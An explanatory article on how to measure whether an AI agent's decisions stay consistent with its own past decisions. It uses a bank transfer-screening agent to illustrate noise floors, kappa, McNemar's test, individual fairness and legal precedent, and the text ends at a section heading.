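# Checking whether an AI agent's decisions stay consistent with its own past decisions

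## What it means for an agent to agree with its own past decisions

An AI agent is a software system, usually a language model with instructions and tools, that makes decisions about cases. Much of the work that organisations give these agents arrives in a steady stream, such as refund requests, support messages or payments to screen. An agent that decides each case without looking at its earlier decisions may treat a customer in June differently from a similar customer in May, without anyone noticing. Most of the tools for measuring this kind of consistency are older than language models, because medicine has long had to check whether an examiner who sees the same patient twice gives the same answer.

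Suppose a bank uses an agent to screen outgoing transfers. The agent reads each transfer, looks up the customer, and either clears the transfer or flags it for a human investigator. In March, a retired customer sends 4,800 euros to a new payee abroad, and the agent flags the transfer. In April, another retired customer with a similar account history sends 4,700 euros to a new payee in the same country, and the agent clears it. These two decisions alone aren't enough to tell why the outcomes differ. The second customer may have phoned the bank beforehand, the company that supplies the language model may have replaced it in between, or the agent might have flagged or cleared either transfer on any day of the year.

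### Cases and decision records

A case is one item the agent must decide, together with the information available when it decides. Suppose the customer's risk score rose between March and April. If the agent reviews the March transfer again in April and looks up the current score, it is deciding a different case, and a different decision may be correct.

The decision record is the stored history of cases, the information the agent saw, its actions and its decisions. Every check of an agent against its past depends on this record, and gaps in it are hard to repair later. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) studies agents similar to the bank's and lists what to keep: the name and inputs of each tool call, the value it returned, any errors, the model's answer, and how the surrounding software interpreted that answer. The study's own logs were incomplete in two ways. When the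 decision on a case varied between runs, the logging program rewrote the file and left the tool results blank, so nobody could check what the agent had known when it changed its answer. When the program found no valid decision in the model's text, it filled in a default without marking it as one.

A consistency check also needs a rule for when two decisions count as the same. For the bank, the obvious choice is to compare final outcomes, flag or clear, but two runs can both end in a flag after quite different lookups. In Khatchadourian's compliance task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run on 82% of cases but repeated its exact sequence of tool calls on only 44%. Another model made the same calls in the same order on three cases and still changed its decision.

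A coarse comparison can miss differences that matter. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave clinical agents each task five times with identical inputs and compared the medical orders the agents wrote. With the larger of the two models and fairly random sampling, all 43 groups of runs that produced any orders produced differing sets of orders. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark failed every run, so its score did not reflect the differences. The models were small and compressed to run on local hardware, and the result shows that such hidden differences occur but not how common they are elsewhere.

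### Three questions

"Does the agent agree with itself?" covers three questions, and each needs its own test.

Repeatability is agreement between runs of an unchanged agent on the same case, close together in time. To test it, the bank would put one transfer through the agent several times in a few minutes, with the customer lookup frozen. Khatchadourian's compliance task comes close to this. The agent receives 50 invented transaction alerts, has tools for a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, and chooses whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate each alert. Across seven set-ups, the share of cases where all runs gave the same recorded decision ranged from 68% to 100%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because some set-ups had three runs per case and others eight, and more runs give more chances to disagree.

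Stability over time is agreement between decisions on the same case taken days, weeks or months apart. To check it, the bank replays its March transfers in April, running the agent again on the recorded cases under stated conditions and comparing the results with the record. The conditions have to be stated because, as Khatchadourian points out, a rerun with live tools and a rerun with stored tool responses test different things. With live tools, a decision can change because the customer's profile has changed, whereas stored responses keep the case the same, so any disagreement comes from the agent.

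An agent is consistent across comparable cases if it makes the same decision in different cases that are alike in every respect that should affect the decision, such as those of the two retired customers. This kind of consistency is the closest to what customers experience, since a customer rarely has the same transfer decided twice. It is also by far the hardest to check, because someone must first decide which respects should count.

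An agent can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. Suppose the bank's agent flagged every payee with a hyphen in the name. Its decisions would be repeatable and stable over time, but it would treat comparable customers differently for no good reason.

### What can change an agent's decisions

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variable behaviour in agents, sort the causes by where they enter the system. The innermost is random sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how freely it draws:

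P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the agent is about to write its decision, and the only two options are "flag", which scores 2.0, and "clear", which scores 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the agent flags the transfer with probability 0.62, and two runs will disagree 47% of the time. At 0.1, it flags with probability 0.99. This transfer is a borderline case, meaning that an unchanged agent sometimes flags it and sometimes clears it. Real agents write a good deal before they reach a decision, so the random draw may matter earlier. One different token can lead to a different lookup, and everything the agent does next depends on the result. The bank also can't always lower the temperature. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model does not accept a custom temperature, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026).

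Even at temperature zero, where the model takes the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can give different text. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits. In ordinary double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the shape of the batch affects the order of the sums. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can decide between them. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes the inconsistent output of nearly all such services mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). The bank's agent may therefore decide the same transfer one way at a busy hour and another way at night, even though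 no setting has changed.

The model itself may also change while its name stays the same, because a bank usually reaches it through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it. Some names are meant to point to newer models over time. OpenAI switched "chat-latest" to a newer model on 7 October 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. A provider may also fix a fault without changing the name. On 25 September, OpenAI corrected how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In February, it rebuilt the software that serves GPT-5.2, making it about 40% faster, and said the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, had not changed.

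Providers do not announce every change to their models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints but could not confirm them, because two providers they asked did not reply and two more declined to give details. A shift in these probabilities also may not change an agent's decisions, since most of the bank's transfers are presumably clear enough that a small shift would make no difference. Still, a user who relies only on the model's name would have missed all 37 suspected changes.

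An agent's decisions can also change because of the instructions and settings around the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from a session, and an added instruction to be brief. Anthropic's programming interface to the models was unaffected, so testing that interface alone would have found nothing. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when Anthropic later ran a broader set. Early on, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and a bank reading its customers' complaints would have the same difficulty.

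Tools and data also change. A sanctions list may grow, a supplier may recalculate its risk scores, or a database may time out, leaving the agent to decide without the customer's history. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random numbers in the model does not stop a database row from changing.

Some agents also keep a memory, notes from earlier work that go into the model's input on later cases. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant notes affect professional decisions. The study gave eight models stored facts about a user's private life, such as a dislike of waiting, and then a work task in which a tool needed careful settings. With these memories, 38% to 83% of critical settings changed to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The study searched for scenarios that produced the largest effect, so these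 rates describe a worst case. The same effect could still occur at the bank. If the agent stores a remark that one investigator hates being bothered with small sums, it may begin to clear small transfers for everyone.

Finally, the bank may change its policy. If it decides in April to flag all first payments above 4,000 euros to new payees, an agent that kept deciding them as it did in March would be wrong.

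Sampling and computing noise can change an agent's decisions from one minute to the next, so their effects already show up in a repeatability test. The other causes of disagreement mostly require time to pass or someone to change something. Without first measuring repeatability, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between March and April comes from a change in the agent and how much would have appeared between runs on the same afternoon.

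### Counting agreement on one paired table

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 transfers that its agent decided on in March and replays them in April with the stored customer information. Each transfer now has two decisions, which can combine in four ways.

| | April: flag | April: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March: flag** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **March: clear** | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

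A manager first sees the flag rate, the share of cases the agent flags in a period. It looks reassuring because the agent flagged 100 of 1,000 cases, or 10%, in both March and April. Raw agreement, the share of cases that got the same decision both times, also looks reassuring at 92%, since 60 cases were flagged both times and 860 were flagged neither time.

Of the 100 transfers that the agent flagged in March, it flagged 60 again in April and cleared 40, with the same facts on file. A customer whose payment the bank held up in March therefore had about a 40% chance of having it cleared in April. (With only 100 such transfers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%.) Raw agreement doesn't show this clearly because it also counts the 860 transfers that were never in doubt.

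A flip is a case that the agent decides one way at one time and another way later, and the table has 80 of them. Net change is the change in the flag rate, which is zero here. Gross change is the share of cases that flipped in either direction, which is 8% here. The two can differ widely. With a steady flag rate of 10%, gross change could be anything from zero, if the agent flagged the same 100 transfers again, to 20%, if it cleared all of those and flagged 100 others. A chart of the weekly flag rate would be flat in either case. The flag rate could also change without any change in the agent, because the case mix, the proportions of different kinds of transfer that arrive, had shifted.

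Cohen's kappa, written κ, deals with the swamping by asking how much agreement would arise by luck. Imagine an agent that ignores the transfers and flags 10% of them at random, in March and again in April. It would flag a given transfer both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and clear it both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So it would agree with itself on 82% of transfers while paying no attention to any of them. Kappa takes the observed agreement above this chance level and divides it by the most there could have been:

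κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance. The bank's agent scores a little over 0.5.

Kappa depends heavily on how rare flags are. *Visual assessment of movement quality* used it on assessors who scored the same single-leg squats twice. They agreed with themselves on 94% of judgements, hardly more than the bank's agent, but their kappa was 0.82 because their two categories were less lopsided, so less of the agreement could be put down to chance. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* has an item on which raters agreed 97% of the time with a kappa of only 0.027 (using a version for several raters), because nearly all the answers fell into one category. One proposed remedy sets the chance level at 50%, as for a coin toss, which gives the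 bank 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. This seems of little use to the bank, because an agent tossing a coin would flag half of all transfers, and the 92% was misleading precisely because flags are rare. Publishing the four counts is better than publishing any single coefficient.

McNemar's test answers something else: whether the flips run more in one direction than in the other. Call the flips from flag to clear b and those from clear to flag c. If neither direction is favoured, each flip is like a fair coin toss, so b should be about half of b + c, with a variance of (b + c) / 4. Squaring the gap between b and its expected value and dividing by that variance gives

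χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For the bank, the statistic is (40 − 40)² / 80 = 0. The exact version of the test, set out in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, gives a p-value of 1.0 whenever the two kinds of flip are equal in number. The test found no net change between March and April, which a hurried reader might misreport as "no significant change". *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* objects that the statistic ignores all the cases that agreed, so 40 flips each way give zero whether there were 1,000 transfers or a million.

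The test can detect a change when many more flips go one way than the other. *Biostatistics*, a guide to tables of this kind, gives the example of 156 patients whose walking distance doctors recorded before and after back surgery. Of these, 37 moved from the shorter to the longer category and 20 moved the other way, so χ² = 17² / 57 = 5.07, with a p-value of 0.024. The gross change was 37% (57 patients), but 40 of those changes cancelled out, so the net change was 11 percentage points.

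Kappa and McNemar's test measure largely different things. If 25 of the bank's transfers had gone from flag to clear and 55 from clear to flag, there would still be 80 flips, raw agreement would still be 92%, and kappa would still be 0.56. But the flag rate would have risen from 8.5% to 11.5%, and McNemar's statistic would be 11.25 instead of 0, with a p-value below 0.001. The bank needs both measures. It also needs to know the noise floor, which neither measure provides. The noise floor is the disagreement to expect between two runs when nothing about the agent has changed. If two runs on the same afternoon also produce about 80 flips, the replay's 80 flips are not evidence that the agent has changed since March.

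### Consistent and wrong, inconsistent and better

None of these measures depends on whether the agent was right about any transfer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) defines consistency separately from correctness, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do the same with a formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, calculate the share p of runs that succeed, and score the task (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0, the lowest score, if it succeeds in half of its runs.

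The most consistent agents can be the least useful. One of Khatchadourian's compliance set-ups returned the same recorded decision in all eight runs on all 50 cases without calling a tool, so it never checked a sanctions list or opened a customer profile. An agent that cleared every transfer would also agree with itself perfectly. In that case kappa would be undefined, which would hint at the problem, because chance agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. But an agent that consistently flagged the same wrong tenth of transfers would have a kappa of 1.

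Conversely, an agent may change its decisions because it has improved. Suppose investigators later find that, in the table with 40 flips each way, the 40 transfers the agent stopped flagging were all legitimate and the 40 it started flagging were all fraudulent. April's agent would then have corrected 80 mistakes. If they found the opposite, it would have made 80 new ones. The flag rate, raw agreement, kappa and McNemar's test are the same in both cases.

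## Why similar cases should be decided alike over time, and when they need not be

An agent can be consistent without being correct, so a bank needs a separate reason to care about consistency. The usual reason is the principle of justice that like cases deserve like treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the modern mathematical form of this principle to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". Courts have long applied the same principle and have had to decide what to do when an earlier decision now looks wrong.

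### Following a decision that may have been wrong

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a court normally decides a case as it decided similar ones before. Lawyers call this following precedent, or stare decisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes two ways a court can avoid following an earlier decision. It can distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference in the new one, or it can sometimes overrule the earlier decision as wrong. If the retired customer in April phoned the bank before sending her money, the bank can distinguish her transfer from the one it flagged in March. If she didn't, and the cases don't differ in any other relevant way, the bank must either flag her transfer too or admit that one of the two decisions was a mistake.

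Courts sometimes follow a past decision even when most of their judges think it was wrong. Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, gives the example of a Texas law that required doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients to a nearby hospital. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 2016. Four years later it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, although by then most of the justices thought the Texas decision had been wrong.

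The main objection to following past decisions is that repeating a wrong one wrongs the next person. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, warns that if courts follow one wrong decision, it soon becomes a whole line of wrong decisions. He quotes Hobbes, who wrote in 1651, "No mans error becomes his own Law; nor obliges him to persist in it." Suppose the bank had no good reason to flag the March transfer, and the delay made the customer miss a hospital bill. Flagging the April transfer for consistency would hold up a second person's money without helping the first. An agent also decides far more cases than a court does, so it could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

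An appeal to equality doesn't answer this objection if the earlier decision was plainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." Perry gives the example that executing one innocent defendant is no reason at all to execute another. But equality does matter when more than one answer is acceptable. If the bank's policy leaves open whether to flag a certain kind of transfer, neither choice is an error, and there is no good reason to hold up one customer's money and not another's. Many borderline cases are probably like this.

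Perry extends the argument to cases where nobody is sure which decision was right. Let p_then be the probability that the earlier decision-maker was right and p_now the probability that the present one is. Let C be the value of a correct decision, and F the extra value of treating two people alike, which counts only if the earlier decision was correct. The present decision-maker should follow the past if

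p_now × C < p_then × (C + F)

If the present decision-maker is no better than the earlier one and has no new evidence, the two probabilities are equal, and any positive F favours following the past. If p_now is 0.6 and p_then is 0.4, following is still better as long as F is more than half of C. But if the bank has switched to a much better model, which is right in 90% of the cases where the two disagree while the old one is right in 10%, F would have to be more than eight times C. Perry has no way of measuring F against C, so the formula can't settle a wide range of cases between these extremes. It does show that the choice depends heavily on whether April's agent is a better judge than March's.

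The bank can also sometimes correct its earlier decision, which courts often can't do. The equality argument for precedent assumes that it is too late for this. If the bank finds in April that it wrongly held up a transfer in March, it may still be able to release the money and treat both customers correctly. It usually can't undo a fraudulent transfer that it cleared, because the money has gone.

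Predictability is another reason to follow past decisions. People can plan around decisions they can foresee, which can justify following even some wrong ones. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that courts rarely meet exactly the same question twice, so precedent matters mostly when it makes them ignore even relevant differences for the sake of stability. In fraud screening, though, predictability also helps fraudsters, who will send 3,900 euros if they learn that the bank clears everything below 4,000.

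Customers also rely on past decisions. A customer who has paid the same builder every month without trouble may have promised him the next payment by Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the argument from reliance circular, because a past decision creates a legitimate expectation only if the institution has a practice of following its past decisions or some independent reason to follow them. An institution can also end such a practice by announcing that it will. Reliance therefore gives the bank a reason to warn customers of changes where it safely can, but not to avoid changes altogether.

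Peters concludes that consistency is valuable only for its consequences. That may be too strong for borderline cases, where unequal treatment seems unfair even if nobody had planned around the outcome. The conclusion does seem right for a decision the bank knows is wrong.

### Individual fairness and the distance between cases

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into a formula, now known as individual fairness. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent clears transfer x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between transfers x and y, which is 0 if they are alike in every respect that should matter. The rule is

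|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

The constant L sets how quickly decisions may change as cases become less alike. Dwork and colleagues include this constant in the distance itself. Suppose L is 1 and the distance between the two retired customers' transfers is 0.02. If the agent clears one with probability 0.30, it must clear the other with a probability between 0.28 and 0.32.

This rule applies to probabilities rather than outcomes. An agent that clears both transfers with probability 0.5 satisfies it, but the two customers will get different decisions half the time. Applying the formula to the yes-or-no decisions themselves would be too strict. A series of transfers might differ only in amount, rising from 1 euro to 100,000 euros in steps of 1 euro. If L × d is less than 1 for neighbouring transfers, each must get the same decision as the next, so the agent must clear all of them or flag all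 of them.

Whether an agent follows the rule then depends almost entirely on the distance measure. An agent that flags every payee with a hyphen in the name breaks the rule if the measure ignores hyphens, but obeys it if the measure puts hyphenated payees far away from everyone else. The formula doesn't show which measure is right. Dwork and colleagues call access to a justified measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, so that a company doesn't choose the standard for its own decisions.

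Deciding which details make two cases similar is hard even for someone with no stake in the result. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, point out that harmless-looking details, such as a postcode or a taste in music, can stand in for membership of a protected group. Collecting judgements about similarity helps, but according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), nobody can guarantee that every pair of similar people is treated alike when they know only a sample of the distances, which measure how similar people are. A bank would therefore have to approximate the distance between transfers, perhaps by matching them on amount, destination and account history.

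An agent that flagged 10% of transfers at random would satisfy the formula under any distance measure. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a limit on a system otherwise designed to make good decisions.

### Adding time to the rule

The original formula takes no account of the order in which people arrive. Gupta and Kamble add time in two ways. Let x_t be how favourable the decision at time t is to the person concerned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c_t be that person's case. Fairness-across-time requires

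|x_t − x_s| ≤ L × d(c_t, c_s) for all times s and t

so each decision must fit both the past and the future. Fairness-in-hindsight requires only

x_t ≥ x_s − L × d(c_t, c_s) whenever s comes before t

so a later person may do better than a similar earlier one, but not worse by more than their differences allow.

Their main example is a bank that starts lending in a new market. It sees only each applicant's age, and it doesn't know whether younger or older people default more often. To use invented numbers, suppose the bank can lend each applicant up to 10,000 euros at 20% interest, and a default loses the whole loan. If 5% of 18-year-olds default, the bank expects to earn 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.14 euros per euro lent and should lend them the maximum. If 30% default, it expects to lose 0.16 euros per euro lent and should lend them nothing.

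The first applicant is 18, and the bank lends her 5,000 euros as a compromise. Under fairness-across-time, it must now lend 5,000 euros to every 18-year-old who applies. On each loan, it gives up 700 euros of profit if 18-year-olds are good risks and loses 800 euros if they are bad risks. After 1,000 such applicants, it is 700,000 or 800,000 euros worse off than it could have been, and the amount grows with each new one. A different first loan wouldn't solve the problem. Lending the maximum costs nothing if 18-year-olds are good risks but loses 1,600 euros each time if they are bad ones.

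This shortfall is called regret. It is the gap between the bank's results and those of the best individually fair rule, which the bank could have used if it had known the default rates from the start. Gupta and Kamble prove that under fairness-across-time, regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions in all but trivial settings. If two possible states of the world call for different rules, the rules disagree about at least one kind of applicant. When such an applicant comes first, any decision is wrong in at least one of the two states, and the bank must repeat it forever. Letting L grow as decisions get older doesn't help, because the distance between identical applicants is zero, and multiplying it by a larger L still gives zero.

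If the bank knew the default rates from the start, it would do no worse in the long run under either rule than under the best individually fair rule. It loses out because it has to commit to a guess about those rates.

Fairness-in-hindsight lets the bank start low and raise its loans later. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, does this in four steps:

1. The bank lists the possible states of the world, here "younger people default more" and "older people default more", and chooses a small loan, ε.
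2. It lends ε to every applicant, whatever their age. After each repayment or default, it multiplies each hypothesis's score by the probability of that outcome under the hypothesis.
3. It stops exploring when one hypothesis has scored more than T times as high as each of the others, where T is the total number of decisions it plans to make. With two hypotheses, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most 1/T.
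4. It assumes that the winning hypothesis is true, finds the most profitable individually fair rule that never lends less than ε, and uses that rule from then on.

Nobody can complain of doing worse than a similar earlier applicant, because everyone in the exploration phase got ε and nobody later gets less.

Choosing ε is the hard part. A tiny loan costs the bank little, but people may rarely default on tiny loans whatever their age, so the bank learns slowly. The bank learns more from a larger loan, but it must then keep offering that loan to people it knows to be bad risks. Suppose the information from each loan shrinks in proportion to ε^m as the loan gets smaller. Gupta and Kamble set ε to T^(−1/(m+1)) and show that regret then grows no faster than T^(m/(m+1)) × log T. When m is 1, this is √T × log T. Going from 10,000 applicants to a million increases this bound about 15-fold, whereas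 regret under fairness-across-time would increase 100-fold. When m is 0, small loans remain informative and regret grows only like log T.

They also show that, in the worst case, no other algorithm that obeys fairness-in-hindsight can do much better. Caution still increases losses. In one of their test problems, a decision-maker not bound by the rule could make the largest possible decision once, learn the truth from the result, and lose at most one unit in total.

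*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) extends the one-sided rule to other comparisons between people, such as a requirement that students pay at most 90% of the adult price. A shop that lowers its price step by step to find the most profitable one still can't raise it again if it goes too far.

### Letting old decisions expire

Early mistakes also stop mattering if past decisions bind only for a while. Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, compare only cases that arrive within K periods of each other, with one case per period. Within that window, two decisions y_i and y_j on cases x_i and x_j must satisfy

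|y_i − y_j| ≤ d(x_i, x_j) + γ

where γ is a small extra allowance. K has to be finite for the same reason that fairness-across-time fails: with no time limit, a bad first guess would restrict every later decision on the same kind of case.

Heidari and Krause's algorithm learns from everything it has seen and predicts the best decision for the new case. It then computes the range that the last K decisions allow. If the prediction falls outside that range, the algorithm uses the nearest value inside it. Heidari and Krause prove that the range always contains a value, and that staying within it delays the algorithm by at most K/γ periods once it has learned a good rule.

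That delay could matter to the bank. Suppose its agent has always cleared a certain kind of transfer and now learns that it should always flag it. If K is 1,000 and γ is 0.1, the probability of a flag can rise by only 0.1 per 1,000 such transfers, so the agent needs about 9,000 of them to go from never flagging to always flagging.

In an experiment with crime data from 1,994 US communities, predictions became less accurate as K grew, and lost accuracy faster as γ shrank, though the overall loss was modest. Without the rule, the learning method made some predictions so uneven that, on a scale from 0 to 1, consecutive predictions would have broken the rule unless γ was above 0.8.

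For yes-or-no decisions, the guarantee again covers only probabilities. Heidari and Krause think people care mainly about the outcome they actually get, but note that requiring consistent outcomes can make learning impossible. *Grace Period is All You Need* (2024) describes a compromise that allows a small, stated probability of unequal treatment between people who arrive close together. The bank could similarly check, for example, that at least 95% of comparable pairs within 30 days get the same decision.

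A time window allows slow drift. Each month's decisions could be similar to the previous month's, yet December's could be the opposite of January's.

### Why the one-sided rule fits flagging badly

A flag delays a customer's payment, so it seems natural to count clearing as the favourable decision. Under fairness-in-hindsight, an agent that has cleared a transfer must then clear every later transfer just like it, but it may also start clearing transfers like those it once flagged.

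But fraud keeps changing. Suppose the agent clears payments to accounts at a new payment company in June, and in July investigators discover that criminals are using the company to collect stolen money. The one-sided rule would require the bank to keep clearing those payments. Starting cautiously wouldn't solve this, because the bank would have to flag nearly everything at first, which for 1,000 transfers would mean close to 1,000 investigations instead of the usual 100. Once it relaxed its treatment of some kind of transfer, criminals could switch to that kind, and the bank couldn't become stricter again. Gupta and Kamble prove their results assuming that the consequences of each decision follow a fixed pattern, and they leave changing patterns to future work.

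A flag can also protect the customer whose payment it delays, for example when a fraudster has persuaded her to send away her savings. Perry makes a similar point about a rule that would repeat only overly generous decisions. In most civil lawsuits, treating one side better means treating the other worse, so such a rule gives no clear answer. For the bank, a general presumption that like cases will be treated alike, with stated exceptions in both directions, seems more workable than a rule under which decisions can only become more lenient.

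### Legitimate reasons to depart from past decisions

Courts also treat consistency as a presumption. In a 2022 decision, the US Supreme Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command", as Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares AI models to judges. For the bank, four kinds of reason can justify deciding a transfer differently from a similar earlier one: a new policy, new evidence, a corrected error and changed circumstances.

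A new policy is the easiest explanation to check because it has a start date and covers a known set of cases. A new rule to flag first payments above 4,000 euros, for example, would not explain a rise in flags on small payments to familiar payees.

New evidence about a particular transfer can justify a different decision. If another bank has reported the payee's account since March, the bank can distinguish the April transfer from the March one, as a court would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a court can't rely on a fact that was also present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier decision was wrong. The same limit should apply to the bank. If both customers were retired, the April customer's retirement can't explain why the agent treated her differently. The decision record should also show that the agent had the new evidence when it decided,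 since anyone can find some difference between two transfers afterwards.

A new decision corrects an error when the policy and the evidence are the same but the earlier decision was wrong. Courts generally need more than a change of opinion to overrule a case. They often require the earlier decision to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. The bank needs a similar standard, such as a finding by an investigator, because otherwise it could call every flip a correction. If the bank finds an error, it should decide the next case correctly and also look for other customers the error harmed.

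A change in the world is the hardest reason to check. The bank still wants to flag likely fraud, and the transfer looks just like earlier ones, but the same facts now indicate a different risk. For example, if confirmed fraud among payments to the new payment company rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the bank would have a good reason to flag more of them. But something is always changing, so the bank should be able to point to dated evidence about the kind of transfer it now treats differently. If the fraud later moves elsewhere, the bank no longer has that reason for the extra flags.

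If the provider replaces the model, the change may explain why two similar customers got different decisions, but the bank would still need one of the four listed reasons to justify the difference.

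## How often an unchanged agent disagrees with itself

Before the bank asks why its agent decided a transfer differently in April, it needs to know whether the agent changed at all. When the bank replayed 1,000 March transfers, 80 decisions flipped, 40 in each direction. An unchanged agent could have produced that table. Suppose it always flags 20 of the transfers, always clears 820, and decides the other 160 as if by tossing a coin. Over two runs, it would on average flag 40 of those 160 both times, clear 40 both times, and flip 40 in each direction. Across all 1,000 transfers, that makes 60 flagged both times, 860 cleared both times and 40 flipped in each direction, the same counts as in the bank's replay.

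An agent with no randomness could also have produced the table, if something had reversed 80 of its decisions since March. In that case, the bank should find out what reversed them. But if 160 transfers are coin tosses, their senders are subject to chance every day of the year, and searching for what happened in April is a waste of time. The bank can't tell which is true from one run in each month, however many transfers it replays.

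### Separating change from noise

Let p be the probability that the agent flags a particular case on a single run. Two runs disagree if the agent flags and then clears, which has probability p(1 − p), or clears and then flags, which has probability (1 − p)p. The chance of disagreement is therefore

D = 2p(1 − p)

D is zero when the agent always makes the same decision and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.9, two runs disagree 18% of the time. The noise floor for a set of cases is their average D. If the agent is equally likely to decide either way on 160 of 1,000 transfers and always makes the same decision on each of the others, the noise floor is 160 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 8%.

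The bank can only measure the noise floor by running the same cases more than once, because agents with the same flag rate can have different noise floors. If the agent flagged each transfer with probability 0.1, the flag rate would be 10% and two runs would disagree on 18% of transfers. If it always flagged the same 100 transfers and cleared the rest, the flag rate would also be 10%, but two runs would never disagree.

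Now let p₁ be the probability of a flag in March and p₂ the probability in April. A March run and an April run disagree with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

Two March runs disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two April runs with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of these is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

Subtracting the average disagreement within each month from the disagreement between months leaves

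p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)²

Subtracting the average disagreement within each period from the disagreement between periods cancels the noise, and the result depends only on how far the probability moved. Suppose the agent flagged a transfer with probability 0.9 in March and 0.6 in April. A March run and an April run disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Two March runs disagree with probability 0.18 and two April runs with probability 0.48, which average 0.33. The difference is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 change in probability. The agent did change, but noise accounts for 0.33 of the 0.42 disagreement between the months.

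The bank needs to measure the noise in both months. Subtracting only the March figure would give 0.24, and subtracting only the April figure would give −0.06. If the bank ran each transfer only once in March, it can't measure that month's noise after the agent has changed unless it can still run the old agent.

Over many cases, the subtraction gives the average of (p₁ − p₂)². Squares are never negative, so a rise on one transfer can't cancel a fall on another, as it can in the flag rate. But squaring makes small shifts hard to see, and different patterns of change can give the same average. An average of 0.01 could mean that the agent completely reversed 1% of its decisions, or that every transfer's probability moved by 0.1.

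Two runs per month are enough to estimate this average. Each transfer then has two March decisions and two April decisions. Comparing every March run with every April run, and subtracting the disagreement within the months, gives each transfer one of three scores:

- 1 if both March runs gave one decision and both April runs gave the other
- −0.5 if the two runs disagreed in March and also in April
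- 0 in every other case

One transfer's score reveals very little, but the average over many transfers is an unbiased estimate. If an unchanged agent tosses a coin on 160 of 1,000 transfers, about 20 of them will score 1 and about 40 will score −0.5, so the total is about zero. If the agent has no randomness and something reversed 80 of its decisions, those 80 score 1 and the average is 0.08. The coin-tossing agent's average would fall within about 0.011 of zero 95% of the time, so the bank could easily tell the two cases apart.

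*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this subtraction. It compares an agent's whole sequence of actions before and after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the task. The method also needs at least two runs under each condition. When only the flag-or-clear decision is compared, it gives 2(p₁ − p₂)². To judge whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the researchers divide the average score by its standard error, which they estimate from the spread of scores across cases.

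All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the March and April runs took place under similar conditions. The computers that run the model can make both assumptions false.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

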